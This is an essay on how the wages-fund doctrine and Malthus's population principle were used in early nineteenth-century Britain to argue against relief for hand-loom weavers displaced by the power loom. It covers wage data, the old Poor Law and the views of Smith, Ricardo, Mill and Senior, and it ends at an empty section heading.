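# The wages-fund doctrine, Malthusian theory and relief for workers displaced by machines

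## Hand-loom weavers, poor relief and economists before 1834

The wages-fund doctrine and the population principle are two theories from early nineteenth-century economics. The wages-fund doctrine held that employers had already set aside the capital that would pay wages in a given period, so the average wage was that fund divided by the number of workers. The population principle, which Thomas Robert Malthus published in 1798, held that population grows whenever living standards rise, and that the extra numbers push wages back towards a customary minimum. In Britain, people used both theories to argue against helping workers who had lost their living to machinery. They argued that money for one group of workers would come out of the pay of another because the fund was fixed, and that relief would only add to the number of the poor because population always caught up.

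Much of the dispute concerned the hand-loom weavers of the cotton trade, who wove cloth on manually driven looms, usually at home, and were paid by the piece. The historian Duncan Bythell observes in *The labour force*, a chapter of his book *The Handloom Weavers* (1969), that cotton weavers did not exist as a group before the 1770s and had almost vanished by the late 1840s.

### The boom in weaving and the power loom

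Machines first created the weavers' trade. According to figures collected in Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), a hand spinner in the early 1700s needed more than 50,000 hours to turn a hundred pounds of raw cotton into yarn. Samuel Crompton's spinning mule cut this to 2,000 hours around 1780, and power-assisted mules cut it to 300 by about 1795. Yarn became cheap and plentiful, but all of it still had to be woven on hand looms. Weaving was easy to learn and cost little to take up, so former spinners and farm labourers moved into it. The economic historian William Cunningham reports in *The Industrial Revolution* that farmers could keep their labourers only by raising wages.

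Historians disagree about when hand-loom weavers prospered. Acemoglu and Johnson date the weavers' "golden age" to roughly 1780 to 1800, when a weaver might earn 40 shillings for a four-day week. Robert Allen, in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2016), dates it to 1793 to 1814.

The power loom, a machine-driven factory loom, was slow to threaten hand-loom weavers. Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman, built the first one in the 1780s but never made a profit from it. William Horrocks of Stockport patented a workable design in 1803. By the usual estimates, Britain had 2,400 power looms in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833. Estimates of how much more the machine could produce differ. Acemoglu and Johnson quote the historian David Landes, who thought that by the mid-1820s a boy with two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a cottage weaver. Allen's figures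 for loom speeds and working hours imply a figure nearer four times, at least against a good weaver.

### What the weavers earned

The statistician George Henry Wood published the standard wage series in 1910. Acemoglu and Johnson take their figures for weavers' earnings and numbers from him. The earnings are in old pence, with 12 to the shilling and 240 to the pound.

| Year | Hand-loom weaver's weekly earnings | Hand-loom weavers | Weavers in factories |
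|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 240d | 184,000 | few |
| 1820 | 99d | 240,000 | 11,000 |
| 1830 | 75d | 240,000 (1831) | 56,000 (1831) |

Cotton factory workers, including spinners, earned about 121d a week in 1806 and 124d in 1820. A hand-loom weaver therefore went from earning twice a factory wage to earning a fifth less than one. Weavers could also buy less food. A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated that a weaver's weekly income would buy 281 pounds of provisions in 1797–1804 and 103 pounds in 1818–1825, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

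These figures are less reliable than they look. The piece rates are well documented, but a weaver's income also depended on how much he wove. Weavers seem to have worked longer as rates fell, so weekly earnings probably understate the fall in hourly pay. The decline also varied by place. Near Colne, in north-east Lancashire, a weaving family's weekly earnings fell from 52 shillings in 1814 to just over 23 in 1820, while near Oldham the wage for a 63-hour week fell from 13s 9d to 9s, a much gentler decline. Much of the testimony comes from inquiries that Parliament opened in response to weavers' petitions, and petitioners had reason to describe conditions at their worst. But the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond found the same decline in evidence from a wide range of people, some of them hostile to the weavers.

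The counts of weavers and looms are less reliable than the wage figures. Wood gives exactly 240,000 hand-loom weavers for 1820, 1823, 1824, 1825 and 1831, so the number must be a rounded guess carried forward. An account of 1823 in the Modern History Sourcebook puts the number of power looms in Great Britain at "not less than ten thousand", which is hard to reconcile with 14,150 three years earlier unless its writer was being very cautious. The direction of the wage series is not in serious doubt, but no single year's figure can be relied on.

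The timing also weakens the link Acemoglu and Johnson draw between the power loom and the collapse in earnings, because most of the fall came before 1820, when there were few power looms. If 14,150 power looms each matched a good hand weaver's pace and ran for 50 per cent more hours, they did the work of about 21,000 weavers, less than a tenth of the trade. That could depress the piece rate, but it seems unlikely to have cut earnings by 59 per cent. Over the same years the number of hand-loom weavers rose by almost a third, and the wartime boom ended. The House of Commons Select Committee on Emigration (1827) blamed a combination of two causes, a check to trade and "an increased facility of production". The mixture mattered for policy because machines would remain even if trade recovered, and because the growth in the number of weavers allowed people to argue that there were simply too many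 of them.

### Why so few left

In the first two decades of the century, hand-loom weavers had almost no other work to move into. Spinning, the most closely related trade, was already a factory industry. Cotton factories employed 126,000 people in 1820, about half the number of hand-loom weavers, and the owners of power looms preferred women and children, whom they could pay less. In 1827 the Emigration Committee found most other occupations so full that weavers could hardly move into them, and it saw little hope that a revival of trade would bring their work back.

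The committee also distinguished weavers who lived in the manufacturing towns from those scattered through the countryside on farms of a few acres. The rural weavers paid high rents for their land, partly from what they earned by weaving, so a family could not easily give up weaving without losing the land as well.

Changes in the number of hand-loom weavers fit a shortage of other jobs better than the older explanation, that weavers stayed in the trade out of stubbornness. Once factory work expanded, their number fell from 240,000 in 1831 to 135,000 in 1839 and 53,000 in 1847. Those who remained were often people no factory wanted. W. E. Hickson, an assistant commissioner who reported on the weavers in 1840, believed that the young were earning better wages or leaving, and that the old remained, with failing sight and barely the strength to throw the shuttle. Cunningham, however, thought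 that weavers clung to the freedom to set their own hours and were "most reluctant to seek other employment", and Landes said much the same. They were surely right in part, since factory discipline was harsh and weavers said so.

Very low pay could also keep the hand loom in use. Another official of the period, a Mr Symons, noted that the power loom could have woven many fabrics that were still made by hand only because hand weavers' wages were so low.

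### Allen's model: high wages and the invention of the loom

Allen argues that the weavers' prosperity brought on their ruin. His starting point is that a weaver's income was what remained from the price of the cloth after everyone else had taken their share:

weekly income = (price of a piece − cost of yarn − manufacturer's costs and income) × pieces woven per week

Around 1770, weavers earned about a building labourer's wage. When cheap yarn set off the boom, their earnings rose well above it. Allen treats the excess as a rent on a scarce skill. Replacing a weaver with a machine now saved more money, so even a less efficient machine could be profitable.

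To test this he calculates the return on a mill of 100 power looms, which cost about £4,500 to build and equip. The rate of return r is the one that solves

K = Σ (pq − C) / (1 + r)^t, for t = 1 to 10 years,

where K is the cost of the mill, p the price of a piece of cloth, q the yearly output and C the yearly running costs. Output depends on loom speed, which Allen measures in picks (passes of the shuttle) per minute, averaged over stoppages. A good hand weaver managed 65. Horrocks's loom of 1803 managed 35.

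A power loom working at half the speed of a man could compete because the factory ran for 12 to 14 hours a day, employed women at lower wages, and used Thomas Johnson's dressing machine. This machine, also patented in 1803, stiffened the warp threads with flour paste before they went on the loom, so that one weaver could mind two looms. Allen assumes that investors wanted a return of 10 to 15 per cent. At the prices of 1800–14, a loom used with a dressing machine reached that return at 36 to 38 picks a minute, very close to the speed of Horrocks's loom when it came into use.

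Allen then estimates that without the boom, if weavers had gone on earning a labourer's wage, the cloth would have sold for 249 pence a piece instead of 279. The break-even speed would have risen to about 64 picks, which, by his dating, looms did not reach until 1822. Somebody would have had to pay for two decades of development with nothing to sell. He concludes that perhaps nobody would have, and that the power loom might never have been developed.

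The evidence is too weak to support that last step. Allen's best support is the linen industry of Ulster, where wages were low. Manufacturers there still wove by hand in the 1840s, although cotton power looms needed only small changes to weave linen. They turned to power looms in the 1850s, after famine and emigration had made labour scarce. This is good evidence that wages determine when manufacturers adopt an existing machine, but much weaker evidence that wages determine whether anyone invents it. High wages explain well why Horrocks's slow loom made money, but not why Cartwright started work on his. He spent about £30,000 on it, most of it apparently between 1785 and 1790, and on Allen's own estimates weavers in the late 1780s were earning about as much as labourers.

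### The old Poor Law and the weavers' allowances

A weaver who could not live on his earnings could apply to his parish. Acts of 1597–98 and 1601 had made every English parish responsible for its own poor. Officials called overseers levied a local property tax, the poor rate, and spent it on those with no means of support. Most recipients got outdoor relief, in their own homes, and the rest got indoor relief, in a workhouse. In his survey of the English Poor Laws, the economic historian George Boyer estimates that spending rose from 1.0 per cent of national product in 1748–50 to a peak of 2.7 per cent in 1818–20. The burden was heaviest in the grain counties of the south, where 15 to 23 per cent of the population received relief in 1802–03, compared with less than 10 per cent in the north.

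The allowance system, under which parishes topped up low wages, drew the most criticism. Its most famous version dates from May 1795, when the magistrates of Berkshire, meeting at Speenhamland, guaranteed each household a minimum income that varied with the price of bread and the size of the family. Boyer finds that parishes usually adopted such scales in years when food was expensive and dropped them afterwards. In some places they lasted or came back. Senior and Chadwick's *Poor Law Commissioners' Report of 1834* prints scales that the Cambridge magistrates issued in 1821 and 1829. The 1821 scale allowed a single man the price of four quartern loaves a week and a married couple the price of seven.

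Boyer argues in *Politics and Welfare* that part of this money subsidised employers, because grain farmers laid off much of their workforce each winter and relied on the poor rate to support them.

Weavers received allowances too, though these are usually associated with southern farm workers. At Gisburn in Yorkshire, the parish's rule was to make up a family's income to 1s 6d a head. A weaver there who wove three pieces a week at 1s 3d each earned 3s 9d. With a wife and four children, his family was due 9s, so the parish paid the remaining 5s 3d. At Darlington, the scale for linen weavers was 2s for each parent and 1s 6d for each child under twelve.

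In Lancashire, the practice of paying allowances to weavers seems to have followed the power loom. Cunningham cites evidence that allowances were unknown in Oldham in 1824. By 1833 the parish authorities there, who were careful with money, gave permanent relief to weavers but to no other able-bodied men. He also quotes a Mr Henderson, who reported on the weaving district in 1833 and found that able-bodied weavers with more than two children under ten generally received allowances.

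Henderson thought the usual complaint that allowances made men idle did not apply to weavers. A farm labourer whom the parish sent from farm to farm gained nothing by working hard. A weaver worked at known piece rates, so the overseers could calculate what an industrious man would earn and base the allowance on that figure. If he earned less because he was slack, the allowance did not make up the difference. If anything, Henderson wrote, the system stimulated weavers "beyond their powers". His testimony is more persuasive because he was gathering evidence for the same Royal Commission that went on to condemn allowances.

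The main weakness of poor relief was its local tax base. In east Lancashire in the mid-1820s, about 60,000 of 150,000 people were hand-loom weavers, according to the Open University's *'Alas Poor Weavers'*, an article on the power-loom breaking of April 1826. When the trade failed there, the ratepayers who had to support the weavers were shopkeepers and small farmers who depended on the same trade. The Emigration Committee reported that many local funds were nearly exhausted and that the poorer ratepayers now depended on relief themselves. Bythell, in *The problem of poverty*, judges that public and private charity together at least kept the weavers from dying of want. *'Alas Poor Weavers'* disputes this, citing many early deaths in the parish records from 1826 onwards, but gives no count.

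### The economists and their audience

Adam Smith, a Scottish philosopher, wrote the founding text of political economy, *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), which also left the field generally suspicious of laws that regulated trade and wages. Malthus, a clergyman who taught at the East India Company's college, attacked the Poor Laws for encouraging the poor to marry and have children. David Ricardo, a retired stockbroker, made the subject a tight deductive system in his *Principles* of 1817, and in 1821 he changed his mind about whether machinery could hurt workers. John Ramsay McCulloch, a Scottish journalist and lecturer, was Ricardo's chief populariser. Nassau Senior, a lawyer, became Oxford's first professor of political economy in 1825. John Stuart Mill, a philosopher and East India Company official, belongs mostly to the years after 1834. His *Principles of Political Economy* appeared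 in 1848 and was the standard textbook for decades.

Several of these men had direct access to government. Ricardo sat in the Commons from 1819 until his death in 1823 and served on its Select Committee on the Poor Laws. Malthus never entered Parliament, but Boyer lists his attacks on poor relief, its rising cost and the farm labourers' revolt of 1830–31 among the reasons ministers appointed a Royal Commission on the Poor Laws in 1832. Senior wrote its report with Edwin Chadwick, a lawyer and civil servant. Cunningham dates the economists' influence earlier and blames it for Parliament's repeal in 1813 of the old clauses that let magistrates fix wages. If he is right, the influence was Smith's more than anyone's, since Ricardo had not yet written his *Principles* and McCulloch was unknown.

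Most people learned political economy second-hand. McCulloch wrote for *The Scotsman* and, for some twenty years, for the *Edinburgh Review*, which politicians of both parties read. Jane Marcet's *Conversations on Political Economy* (1816) explained the subject through dialogues between a teacher and a pupil. In 1827 Harriet Martineau published *The Rioters*, a tale about the loom-breaking of the previous year. From 1832 she turned the economists' doctrines into monthly stories, *Illustrations of Political Economy*, which far outsold anything by Ricardo.

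## The wages fund: a fixed sum divided among workers

### Wages paid out of the last harvest

A labourer who ploughs in autumn needs food and other necessities long before the crop is harvested the following summer. In the first book of *The Wealth of Nations*, Smith based part of his account of wages on this delay. He observed that few people who till the ground own enough to keep themselves until harvest, so a farmer maintains them out of his "stock", the goods he has saved from earlier production. The farmer expects the crop to replace what he advanced and to leave him a profit. Smith thought manufacturing worked in much the same way, since most workmen needed a master to advance them materials and wages until they finished the job.

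Smith concluded that the demand for labour could grow only with "the funds which are destined for the payment of wages". These came from the spare income of the rich, who hired servants with it, and the spare stock of masters, who hired journeymen. He did not think the funds stayed fixed for long, because they grew with national wealth, and he held that their growth did more than their size to raise wages. A common labourer in New York earned the equivalent of two shillings sterling a day, more than a labourer in London, although England was much the richer country. In the same chapter he described wages as the result of a bargain between masters and workmen, in which the masters could usually hold out longer. Vint (2017), in *John Stuart Mill, the Bargaining Theory of Wages and the Trades Unions*, traces both the wages-fund doctrine and its later rival, the bargaining theory, to that chapter.

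Smith's successors developed a stricter argument, which *The Wages Fund Theory* (Breit, 1961) reconstructs. Production takes time, so workers this year consume last year's output, and nobody can add to that stock until the new output is ready. The fund is this physical stock of bread, clothing and fuel, and money wages are only a means of drawing on it. When the new output arrives, the employer recovers his advance with a profit and decides how much to advance for the next round. The fund is therefore fixed within one period of production but can change from one period to the next.

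### The formula

If the stock is fixed and employers share all of it out among the workers, the average wage follows by division:

average wage = wages fund ÷ number of workers

McCulloch thought this hardly needed proof. He described it as a division sum in which capital was divided by the number of labourers. *Wages and Capital* (1896), a history of the doctrine by the American economist Frank Taussig, quotes a note of 1828 in which McCulloch declared that capital was the only fund from which labourers "can draw a single shilling". McCulloch concluded in his essay on wages that any scheme to raise wages that did not raise the ratio of capital to population "must be nugatory and ineffectual".

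Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy*, was more careful about what went into the fund. He counted only circulating capital, which is used up and renewed in each round of production, and only the part of it that employers spent directly on labour. He then added the wages of servants, soldiers and others whose pay did not come out of capital. He warned that it was "elliptical" to say that wages depended on population and capital. With these reservations, he was as firm as McCulloch that the general level of wages "cannot, under the rule of competition, be affected by anything else".

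Henry Fawcett, a follower of Mill, gave one of the clearest statements of the doctrine in 1860. He defined a country's capital as the part of its past produce saved to aid future production, and the wage fund as the part of that capital which pays for labour. Wages therefore "depend directly upon the amount of this fund, and inversely upon the number" of labourers. In the textbook he published three years later, Fawcett left out Mill's warning about the elliptical wording.

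Senior was the one leading economist who asked what determined the size of the fund. He objected to the word "capital" because it covered many things that workers never consumed. In his view the fund depended on how productive labour was in making workers' goods, and on how many people were making them. He imagined two parishes of 24 labouring families each. In the first, 18 families produce goods for all 24. In the second, only 12 do, and the rest work for landlords, the government or capitalists. If labour is equally productive in both, wages are 50 per cent higher in the first parish. (As Breit quotes him, Senior puts the difference at one-fourth. This must be a slip, because he then says that wages would be equal if labour in the second parish were more productive by a half.) The example matters for relief because it shows that workers could have more bread and clothing if some of the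 people who made things for the rich made those goods instead.

### When the formula explains wages

Every average is a total divided by a number. If the "fund" means whatever employers end up paying, the formula is true of any economy, however wages are settled, and it rules out no policy at all. A strike or a law that raised wages would simply make the fund bigger. For the formula to explain wages, three things have to hold:

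- Employers settle the size of the fund before they and their workers agree on wages.
- They spend all of it on labour.
- Nobody can add to it from what employers or taxpayers would otherwise have consumed themselves.

Mill admitted exceptions to each of these conditions. Employers did not always spend the whole fund. When trade was slack, a manufacturer stopped hiring or had his capital tied up in goods he could not sell, and that capital temporarily did workers no good. Mill regarded such spells as fluctuations that would cancel out from year to year. But the exception matters more for policy than he suggested, because hand-loom weavers petitioned for help in slumps, when part of the fund is idle and relief need not come out of anybody's wages.

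Mill was also unsure whether employers settled the fund in advance. He defined capital by its owner's intentions, as the part of a man's possessions that he means to use for further production. In a passage that Taussig examines closely, Mill describes a manufacturer who spends some of his money on wages and some on grooms, hunters and hounds. This man can enlarge the fund by deciding to spend more on wages. Mill also describes a hardware maker whose whole stock is iron goods. Although the stock contains no food, more labourers will be fed if the owner sells it and pays wages with money he would have spent on plate and jewels. If the country has no spare food and cannot import any, the labourers stay on short allowance for a season, and the next year the country produces more food and less jewellery.

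Mill was therefore working with two limits on what workers can have, and he did not distinguish between them. Within a season, the limit is the quantity of food in the country. Over a year or more, it is how much the rich choose to consume, which a tax can change.

### One fund and three policies

The source of the money matters a great deal. Suppose a country has 1,000 workers and a wages fund of £36,000, so that the average wage is £36 a year.

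Parliament first sets a minimum wage of £45. At that rate £36,000 will hire only 800 people, and the other 200 lose their jobs. Together, the 800 gain exactly what the 200 lose. Mill used this argument against a legal minimum. He added that since nobody who favoured a minimum wage wanted the unemployed to starve, the state would have to support them by "a forced increase of the wages-fund". In this example, that means raising £9,000 in taxes.

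Now suppose there is no minimum wage, and a machine puts 100 weavers out of work. Assume that employers paid for the machine out of profits and left the fund intact, an assumption Ricardo came to doubt in 1821. According to the doctrine, the 100 would compete for other jobs until, in the long run, all 1,000 were employed again at £36. Until then, the 900 still in work share the whole £36,000 and earn £40 each. The government pays each displaced weaver £18 a year, at a total cost of £1,800. If it taxes employers to raise the money, and they cut their spending on labour by the same amount, the fund falls to £34,200 and the 900 earn £38 each, so the workers bear the cost of the relief.

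In the last case all 1,000 workers have jobs at £36, and Parliament spends £900 on a subsidy that raises the pay of 100 weavers to £45. If the money comes out of what other employers would have spent on wages, the remaining 900 workers get £35 each instead of £36. Mill argued in this way about trades that the law protected by keeping prices high. People could easily see the gain to one group of workers, but they usually missed the small loss to all the others or put it down to some other cause. Mill also did not expect the gain to last, because the favoured employers would have more to invest than their own trade could absorb, and the excess would flow into other trades.

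The results change if the tax falls on people who pay it by giving up luxuries.

| Policy | No addition to the fund | Tax paid out of luxury spending |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage of £45 | 800 earn £45 and 200 have no work | The state hires the 200 for £9,000, and all earn £45 |
| £18 for each of 100 displaced weavers | The other 900 earn £38 instead of £40 | The other 900 still earn £40 |
| Subsidy of £9 for each of 100 weavers | The other 900 earn £35 instead of £36 | The other 900 still earn £36 |

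In the right-hand column the taxpayers lose some wine and some carriages, and no worker's money wage falls. But if the stock of bread is fixed in the first season, the weavers' £1,800 will push up its price, and other workers will eat a little less until farmers produce more.

Mill accepted this result. He wrote that a tax spent on employing the poor would improve the ratio of capital to workers by increasing capital, and that if the claim could be limited to people already alive it would have "no more strenuous supporter than myself". He opposed an open-ended guarantee because he thought it would remove every restraint on population growth. In the most influential textbook of the period, then, the argument that relief was futile depended mostly on the population principle, because the wages fund alone did not establish it.

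### Velvet and bricklayers

One might object to the right-hand column of the table that if the rich buy less velvet, the people who make it lose their jobs, and the poor as a whole are no better off. Mill answered that "demand for commodities is not demand for labour," a proposition he considered one of the most widely misunderstood in political economy. He argued that the manufacturer pays the velvet makers out of his capital before the velvet reaches the shop, and the customer only reimburses him. Customers therefore decide what workers make, but how many workers find jobs, and at what wage, depends on the amount of capital.

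Mill tested this by imagining a man who spends £1,000 a year on velvet and then decides to hire bricklayers instead. To keep the sums simple, Mill assumed that the velvet manufacturer's £1,000 all went on wages.

1. At first, one sum pays for labour. The manufacturer advances £1,000 to velvet makers, and the customer's £1,000 replaces it.
2. The customer switches. Bricklayers now receive his £1,000 directly as wages.
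3. The manufacturer notices the missing order, makes £1,000 less velvet, and so frees that much of his capital.
4. He or someone who borrows from him uses it to employ people in making the bread, clothes and beer that the bricklayers want to buy.

Two sums of £1,000 now pay for labour where there was one before. The customer has less to consume and the workers have more.

A tax for the relief of the poor works like the decision to hire bricklayers. Mill thought the Poor Law was the best proof that his opponents were wrong. If a rich man's purchases helped the poor as much as his alms did, he argued, there would be no reason to tax him for their support, since he might as well spend the money on himself. But every ratepayer could see that the rate reduced his own consumption, and no arrangement of payments could "enable two persons to eat the same food".

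Mill used the same reasoning to defend the income tax against the claim that it hurt the poor by reducing what the rich spent among them. He granted that this was true of money the rich would have saved or paid to servants, though the government might spend just as much of it on hiring people. But he wrote that the part of the tax taken from what they would have spent on goods "falls definitively on the rich, and not at all on the poor".

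The proposition therefore counted against any plan to help weavers by persuading people to buy more hand-woven cloth, because the extra work for weavers would come at the expense of workers elsewhere. But it supported cash relief, provided that the better-off paid the tax for it by consuming less. Mill had no figures to show whether a particular tax met this condition, but he supposed that people paid their taxes "partly, if not chiefly" out of what they would have spent.

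The poor rate in the weaving districts fitted his favourable case poorly, because it fell largely on small local ratepayers. A shopkeeper could pay his rate without taking anything from other workers by eating worse, but he might dismiss his assistant instead. Taxing wealthy households across the country would have been much closer to the velvet buyer example.

The proposition has never been popular with economists, and Grieve (2015), in *Debunking Mill's fourth fundamental proposition on capital*, still calls it "especially contentious". Part of the reason is that Mill had to assume so much, including that the change in demand is gradual and foreseen. If customers stop buying velvet without warning, the manufacturer is left with stock that nobody wants, and his capital and the jobs it supported are lost. Mill admitted that workers lose most of the value of their old skill even when the change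 is gradual. Taussig adds that Mill assumed capitalists could go on advancing more and more goods to workers, without asking whether this would at some point stop being profitable.

One of Mill's own exceptions fits the hand-loom weavers well. He allowed that new demand for a product can give underemployed workers more work without taking capital from any other trade, provided somebody already supports them. He had in mind families who spun or wove at home in the intervals of other work. A weaver who lived partly on a parish allowance and had an idle loom was in nearly the same position. Buying his cloth would have used labour that the ratepayers were already feeding, at the cost of little more than the yarn. Mill called such exceptions more apparent than real because capital still had to support the workers, which is correct in theory but would have made no difference to the weaver.

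### How rigid was the fund?

Historians disagree about whether the economists of the time believed in a fixed fund. Taussig found that most of the main writers from 1815 to 1848 gave the subject only a few vague sentences. They said that wages came out of capital and depended on the ratio of capital to workers, then moved on to population growth, which interested them far more. He found no evidence that they thought much about the fund being fixed. They seldom used the idea of a fixed fund even when writing about strikes, where it would have been a convenient argument. The economist Robert Torrens, who published a book on wages and combinations in 1834, assumed that wages came from capital but still thought that workers acting together might raise them at the expense of profits.

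Vint disagrees. He writes that the doctrine "took on a rigid form at the hands of Malthus and later McCulloch", and that popular writers, politicians and journalists then used it to argue that wages were fixed in any one production period. He adds that popularisers often applied it to a single firm or trade, as in Martineau's tale of a strike in Manchester. Marcet had made the principle sound just as absolute in 1816. When the pupil in her book asks about the ratio of subsistence to people, the governess replies that "it is this alone which regulates the rate of wages". According to Breit, the book went through seven editions in twenty years.

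Breit counts Taussig among the doctrine's chief defenders in the later nineteenth century, and a flexible doctrine was easier to defend than a rigid one, so Taussig was not a neutral judge. But his evidence on Malthus is good. In his *Principles* of 1820, Malthus traced the demand for labour sometimes to capital, sometimes to capital and revenue together, and sometimes to the value of the whole produce, which suggests he did not have a fixed sum in mind. McCulloch is harder to read this way. In later editions of his textbook he wrote that it was idle to suppose employers could influence the average wage by trying to cheapen labour, and Taussig concedes that this sounds somewhat like a rigid fund. Taussig makes a similar concession about Mill, who wrote that if all workers combined to push wages above the market rate, they could succeed only by keeping some of their number permanently out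 of work.

The two historians largely describe different things. Taussig asked what the treatises meant, while Vint was also interested in how people used them. An economist who spent a paragraph on the ratio and three chapters on population left his readers with a bare formula that didn't show the fund could change by the following year.

Applying the wages-fund doctrine to one trade was a worse mistake than treating the national fund as fixed. Even if the country's stock of food is fixed for the season, the share that goes to cotton workers can change. Mill himself described how a manufacturer with brisk orders borrows capital that would otherwise have gone into another business. A story about one town's mills could therefore contain a lesson about wages that Mill's version of the theory did not support.

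Some serious writers were confused as well. In 1856 Charles Morrison, who thought the wages fund was a definite proportion of the nation's capital, calculated that an employer with £10,000 for wages might turn it over five times in a busy year, paying out £50,000, and three times in a dull one, paying out £30,000. Morrison regarded this as a refinement of the doctrine and a warning against strikes that disturbed confidence. Taussig points out that a fund that varies this much with the state of trade might also increase under pressure from workers.

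The careful version of the theory did leave one argument against relief. If next year's fund comes out of this year's profits, a tax that reduces profits will slow the fund's growth. Breit regards this as the main reason believers in the doctrine thought that laws could not raise wages. The worry is reasonable, but to show that relief was useless, somebody would have had to estimate how much of the tax came out of investment and how much less the fund grew as a result. The claim that relief must take from one worker whatever it gives to another holds only if the fund cannot grow. Even in the strict version of the theory, the fund was fixed only until the next harvest, and the hand-loom weavers were in decline for more than thirty years.

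## The population principle: the argument and its failure

Mill objected that guaranteed relief would remove the restraint on population growth. This objection came from Malthus's *An Essay on the Principle of Population*, which first appeared in 1798 and reached its sixth edition in 1826. Malthus believed the Poor Laws had lowered wages by adding to the number of workers, and he wanted Parliament to abolish them very gradually.

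### From higher pay to more workers

Malthus wrote the first edition of his *Essay on the Principle of Population* against William Godwin, a philosopher who thought that people could end want by living as equals. Malthus replied that population would soon outrun food. In the northern states of America, where land was plentiful and people married young, the population had doubled every twenty-five years. Food could not keep up that pace once farmers had taken all the good land. In the much enlarged edition of 1803, he calculated that at that rate Britain's eleven million people would become 176 million in a century. Even if farmers added as much to the harvest every twenty-five years as the whole island then produced, there would be food for only 55 million.

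Something must therefore always hold numbers down. "Positive" checks, such as famine, disease and overwork, shorten lives. "Preventive" checks reduce births, mainly through later marriage. In 1798 Malthus classed every check as misery or vice. In 1803 he added "moral restraint", which meant delaying marriage and staying chaste until it. On this view, labourers could avoid poverty by waiting to marry until they could afford a family, and relief became more objectionable because it gave them less reason to wait.

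He explained the effect on wages as a cycle:

1. A country has enough food to support eleven million people comfortably. They marry early, and the population reaches eleven and a half million before the food supply has grown.
2. More labourers compete for work, so pay falls while food becomes dearer.
3. Hardship discourages marriage, and the population almost stops growing.
4. Cheap labour encourages farmers to break up new land and manure the old. Food catches up, labourers are comfortable again, and the cycle restarts.

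Malthus had no measurements of this cycle. He thought historians had missed it because they wrote about the upper classes and because money wages seldom fell. Prices rose instead, so the labourer became poorer on the same pay.

Ricardo turned the cycle into a theory of where wages settle. He defined the "natural price" of labour as the wage that allows workers to support themselves and keep their numbers constant. If pay rose above it, population would grow and bring pay back down. In 1863 the German socialist Ferdinand Lassalle called this the "iron law of wages", though Ricardo's version was more flexible than the name suggests. Lassalle used the law to argue that workers could escape poverty only by owning the businesses they worked in.

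### Eighteen pence and five shillings

In his best-known argument against relief, Malthus supposes that the rich subscribe enough money to raise labourers' daily income from eighteen pence to five shillings. Every labourer might then expect meat for dinner, but the country has no more meat than before. Buyers bid the price up from eight or nine pence a pound to two or three shillings, and hardly more people eat meat. Farmers could raise more cattle, but only by using land that had grown corn, and the country would then support fewer people.

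Malthus considered the objection that the extra spending would encourage farmers and manufacturers to produce more. He answered that the labourers' imagined riches would encourage population growth even more strongly, so the larger output would have to feed a still larger number of people.

His claim about prices is separate from his claim about population. It applies within weeks and would hold even if nobody had another child. The population claim takes a generation to come true, and could hold even if food were plentiful at the start.

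Malthus found support for the price claim in the bad harvests of 1800 and 1801. By his figures, spending on the poor rose from £3 million to £10 million. He knew of a man who earned ten shillings a week and received another fourteen from his parish. Before the scarcity, the man had bought a bushel of flour for about eight shillings and had two left over; when flour was scarce, he paid twenty-two shillings a bushel and still had two left over. If many families did this, flour would become very expensive.

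But the man's family kept its flour. Malthus acknowledged that high prices made the middle classes eat less bread, and that parish allowances let the poorest buy what was left. Those just above the poor suffered most, because they paid the high prices without any help. His evidence therefore shows that relief in a scarcity moves hunger from one group to another. This is a serious objection, but it does not show that relief fails the people who receive it. Malthus's five-shilling example is also extreme, since it more than triples every labourer's pay in a country that cannot get more food. Aid to one declining trade, in a year of ordinary harvests, would have raised prices much less.

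Malthus supported some forms of relief despite the price claim. Discussing the slump after the war with France, he wrote that it was "not only charitable but just" to spread the distress more widely so that everyone could bear it. He approved of public works such as roads, bridges and canals. He objected to a subscription that would have put the silk weavers of Spitalfields, in London, back to work at their looms, because they would have added cloth to a market that already had too much. This was an argument against subsidising hand-loom weaving, but not against supporting the weavers in other ways.

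He was much harsher about a permanent right to relief. *Notes on Economic History (12)* reprints a notorious passage of 1803 about a man whose parents cannot feed him and whose labour society does not want, a description in which a displaced weaver could easily have recognised himself. Malthus wrote that such a man has no right to any food, and that "at nature's mighty feast, there is no vacant cover for him". He later cut the passage, and in 1817 he admitted that he had probably overcorrected. But he kept his plan to abolish the right to relief. Under the plan, people already married, or engaged to marry within the year, would keep their claim, and anyone who married later would have none.

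### How the two theories fitted together

An *Encyclopædia Britannica* article of about 1820, *Poor-Laws*, combined the population principle with the wages fund. According to the article, the number of people in work "must absolutely depend" on the funds available to maintain labour, so no law could create jobs for everyone who asked. It also described the Poor Laws as encouraging people to marry, whatever the state of those funds.

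The wages-fund doctrine holds that the fund is fixed today, and the population principle holds that the number of workers will grow later, so relief seems to fail both immediately and in the long run. In the earlier example, 1,000 workers shared a fund of £36,000 and earned £36 each. Even if a tax on luxuries raised the fund to £39,600, and the average wage to £39 12s, a believer in the population principle could reply that there would eventually be 1,100 workers and the wage would return to £36.

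The combination is weak, however, because it is hard to see why workers would marry earlier if relief leaves them as a class no better off. The argument works only if relief redistributes money among workers, from single men to fathers, so that having children pays even though the average wage stays the same. Child allowances did this, and some weavers' allowances also rose with family size. A flat payment to every displaced weaver, or a grant to help him learn another trade, would have given him no such reason to have more children.

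### The standard of comfort

The main advocates of the population principle all allowed one exception to it. Higher wages could last if workers came to expect a better life and put off marriage rather than give it up.

Ricardo wrote that the natural price of labour depended on the "habits and customs of the people". He thought an English labourer would consider his wage too low to support a family if it bought only potatoes and a mud cabin. He also thought the market wage could stay above the natural price indefinitely if capital kept growing. Senior went further in lectures at Oxford in 1828. He argued that the desire to improve one's position was strong enough that food tended to grow faster than population, and pointed out that people in civilised countries lived better than their ancestors.

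Malthus himself observed that French labourers were better off after the Revolution and were having fewer children. He believed that they would soon have lost their gains if births had not fallen, and he attributed the change to greater self-reliance.

Mill's view implied that a small amount of help might fail where a large amount would succeed. He expected workers to use up a small rise in pay by having larger families, but thought that a large one might last, because children who grew up in comfort would refuse to marry into poverty. He therefore wanted national education together with measures to end extreme poverty for one generation. He also believed that workers' standard of living could fall permanently if they got used to living badly, which is an argument for supporting people before their wages collapse.

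Once its advocates allowed this exception, they could not show by reasoning alone that relief was futile. They needed to know how strongly and how quickly workers responded to extra income.

### Did allowances raise the number of births?

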